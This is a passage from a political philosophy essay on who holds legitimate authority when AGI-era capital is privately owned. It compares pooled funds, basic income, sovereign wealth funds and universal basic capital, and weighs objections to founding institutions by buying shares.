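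When governments hand public functions to contractors and charities, these private agents may settle other people's rights and duties, for example by deciding who qualifies for welfare or how to discipline a prisoner. Chiara Cordelli argues in *The Privatized State* (2020) that they lack the standing to do this in everybody's name, however competent they are. Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) gives a broader reason to care about equal votes. He thinks people can object to being placed beneath others as inferiors, and that an equal opportunity to influence political decisions helps protect them from this. His view suggests an answer to the Tale of the Slave, which is that the former slave in the last case has to obey 10,001 people but is one of them and not their inferior.

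People who judge institutions by their results will be less persuaded. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that equal votes are valuable only as a means to good government, and he takes seriously the idea of giving better-informed citizens more votes. Goldstein and Salib defend democracy because they expect it to do more for people's welfare than the alternatives. On either view, it would be hard to object to a private benefactor who reliably governed better than an elected council, although Goldstein and Salib don't expect one to. Critics can also point out that unelected officials make many government decisions. Cordelli's defenders can answer that voters have some control over the rules those officials follow, but a contractor may have to follow public rules too.

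The objection therefore depends on what the institution does. Private funding seems fairly harmless for a library, because a town can refuse it and lose only the library. But nobody could refuse the decisions of a privately funded agency with the power to board spacecraft or shut down AI systems, so it matters a great deal whether the people it governs can replace the people who run it.

### A public fund or a share for everyone

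Citizens would depend less on benefactors if they owned capital, individually or through the state. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank proposals for sharing the gains from AGI by how much control they give citizens over capital.

The lowest-ranked arrangement is what Trammell and Ho call a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which robot-owners value one another's cooperation and happen to make an annual gift to everybody else a condition of it. This is roughly the pooling reply without a public institution, and Trammell and Ho don't know of anyone who proposes relying on it. A shock or a new bargain among the owners could end the gifts.

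A basic income comes next, which gives people money but leaves the capital with its owners. A sovereign wealth fund gives them more control, because the state owns shares in companies and can vote them. Alaska's fund pays dividends, while Norway's pays for public services. Universal basic capital goes further by giving the shares to citizens, who can then vote and collect dividends directly. Machines with "kill switches" are at the top, and would let each owner shut down their part of the capital, much as workers can now go on strike.

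Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than scattered individual holdings. Suppose a country gives each of its 100 million citizens $10,000 in voting shares, worth $1 trillion altogether. Few of them will study company policy when each holds only a hundred-millionth of the citizens' votes. If a third of them sell to the same buyer, that buyer gets a third of those votes and the sellers have none left. A fund that held the same shares could vote them all together, as instructed by an electorate in which everyone still has one vote.

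| Arrangement | Equal votes | Membership without payment | Funders cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic equilibrium | None | Only while the donors choose to give | No |
| Basic income | In elections | Yes, for citizens | Only if the state can enforce its taxes |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Yes, if the state is democratic | Yes, for citizens | Yes, while the state keeps the fund |
| Individual capital | Only while people hold equal amounts | At first, but sellers lose their place | No, because each owner controls their own part |

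Judged by the three features, the wealth fund is the most democratic arrangement, but anyone who seized the government would get the fund too. Citizens with their own shares could still receive dividends from companies that had moved elsewhere. Trammell and Ho add that spreading capital widely may protect everyone from a few rich people with armies of drones. A country could have both a public fund for common purposes and personal holdings that people can't sell.

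Trammell and Ho also think people may worry too much about control. Rich countries already support elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour earns little, and it isn't inevitable that they will stop. A rich citizen who cheats on their taxes faces a legal system that the other rich citizens pay for, so each has a reason to keep paying. But this arrangement needs a state that can punish cheats. A wealth fund also needs a state, since shareholders who wanted to create the fund by donation would still have to name somebody to own it for everyone.

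### Who enforces the first title

A title to a galaxy is useful only if somebody can say where the galaxy ends, whether the sale was valid and what happens to a trespasser. If a public authority has to answer these questions, the shares in the pooling reply would already depend on the kind of institution they are supposed to fund.

Nozick would reject this, because he thinks people can justly acquire property before any state exists and that the state's job is to protect the rights they already have. But his own story depends on someone enforcing those rights. It starts inside a minimal state, and to explain why nobody sells themselves completely into slavery, he suggests that the "protective associations" might not enforce such contracts. Whoever decides which contracts to enforce already limits what people can buy and sell, including shares in a future parliament.

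The defender of pooling can also say that flexible influence doesn't need legal titles, because an owner with loyal AIs and enough weapons can hold a galaxy without anyone's permission. This avoids the problem of order, but then the founders' power comes from force. They can admit or exclude whomever they like, and any equal votes would be their concession to everybody else.

Deciding who counts as a member raises the same difficulty. Goldstein and Salib point out that AIs would be cheap to produce and that their makers could choose their political preferences. If every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power would get the most votes. They suggest excluding AIs that merely do what a particular person wants, capping the share of votes that AIs can have, or limiting how fast AIs can reproduce. Many of these rules would have to be in a constitution, where ordinary majorities couldn't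 change them. So somebody has to decide who gets a vote before the first election, and if that decision depends on wealth, equal votes won't undo the advantage.

The argument from order is weaker against share-holders who live under existing governments. Those governments already define property, and their citizens can use it to found new institutions, as Carnegie's money helped towns open libraries. Share-holders might pay for a world assembly in the same way, but its authority would come from existing states, which could grant it by treaty.

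### The five objections after pooling

Pooling helps with some of the critics' five objections to a future of pure ownership much more than with others.

| Objection | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution among humans | Partly answered | Many owners can agree to share, but a sole owner has nobody to agree with |
| Choices that affect everyone | Unanswered | A contract doesn't bind an owner who refuses to sign it |
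| Shared practices | Answered | Willing people can keep up a practice together without dividing it |
| Influence weighted by wealth | Partly answered | Members can choose equal votes, but the wealth they keep still gives them power |
| People without shares | Unanswered | They may receive gifts, but they have no claim to a vote |

The answer on distribution would be complete only if large owners agreed to a tax like Christiano's tax on the nobles and couldn't later escape it. Voluntary gifts fall far short of that because of free-riding.

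A pooled government could force an outsider to obey a ban on dangerous experiments, so the verdict on those experiments might seem too harsh. Using force might well be right, but the outsider never sold the government that authority, so the government would need a justification other than the pooled contributions.

Shared practices are an easier case because they need only the people who take part. Speakers of a small language could fund schools and broadcasts without needing outsiders to join. Money can't create the habit of using the language, but separate ownership doesn't prevent people from keeping it up. This answer would fail if one person owned everything and disliked the language. It also doesn't extend to a court that claims authority over people who never accepted it, which has the same problem as the ban on experiments.

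Members of a pooled institution have some power to insist on equal votes, because they can refuse to contribute without them. Those with little to contribute, such as the 100 owners with one galaxy each, would have little of this power. Even if votes were equal, people with large private fortunes outside the institution could spend them on persuading voters.

People without shares lack even that power to insist. In Nozick's story, they could offer rights over themselves, but full automation would make those rights nearly worthless to buyers, and animals and future people can't offer anything. Founders could still give votes to everyone alive and appoint guardians for those who can't vote. Christiano's point that weak concern for others can support large common projects gives some hope that they would. But people without shares would then have a place only through the founders' goodwill, and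 owners who had stayed out would owe them nothing.
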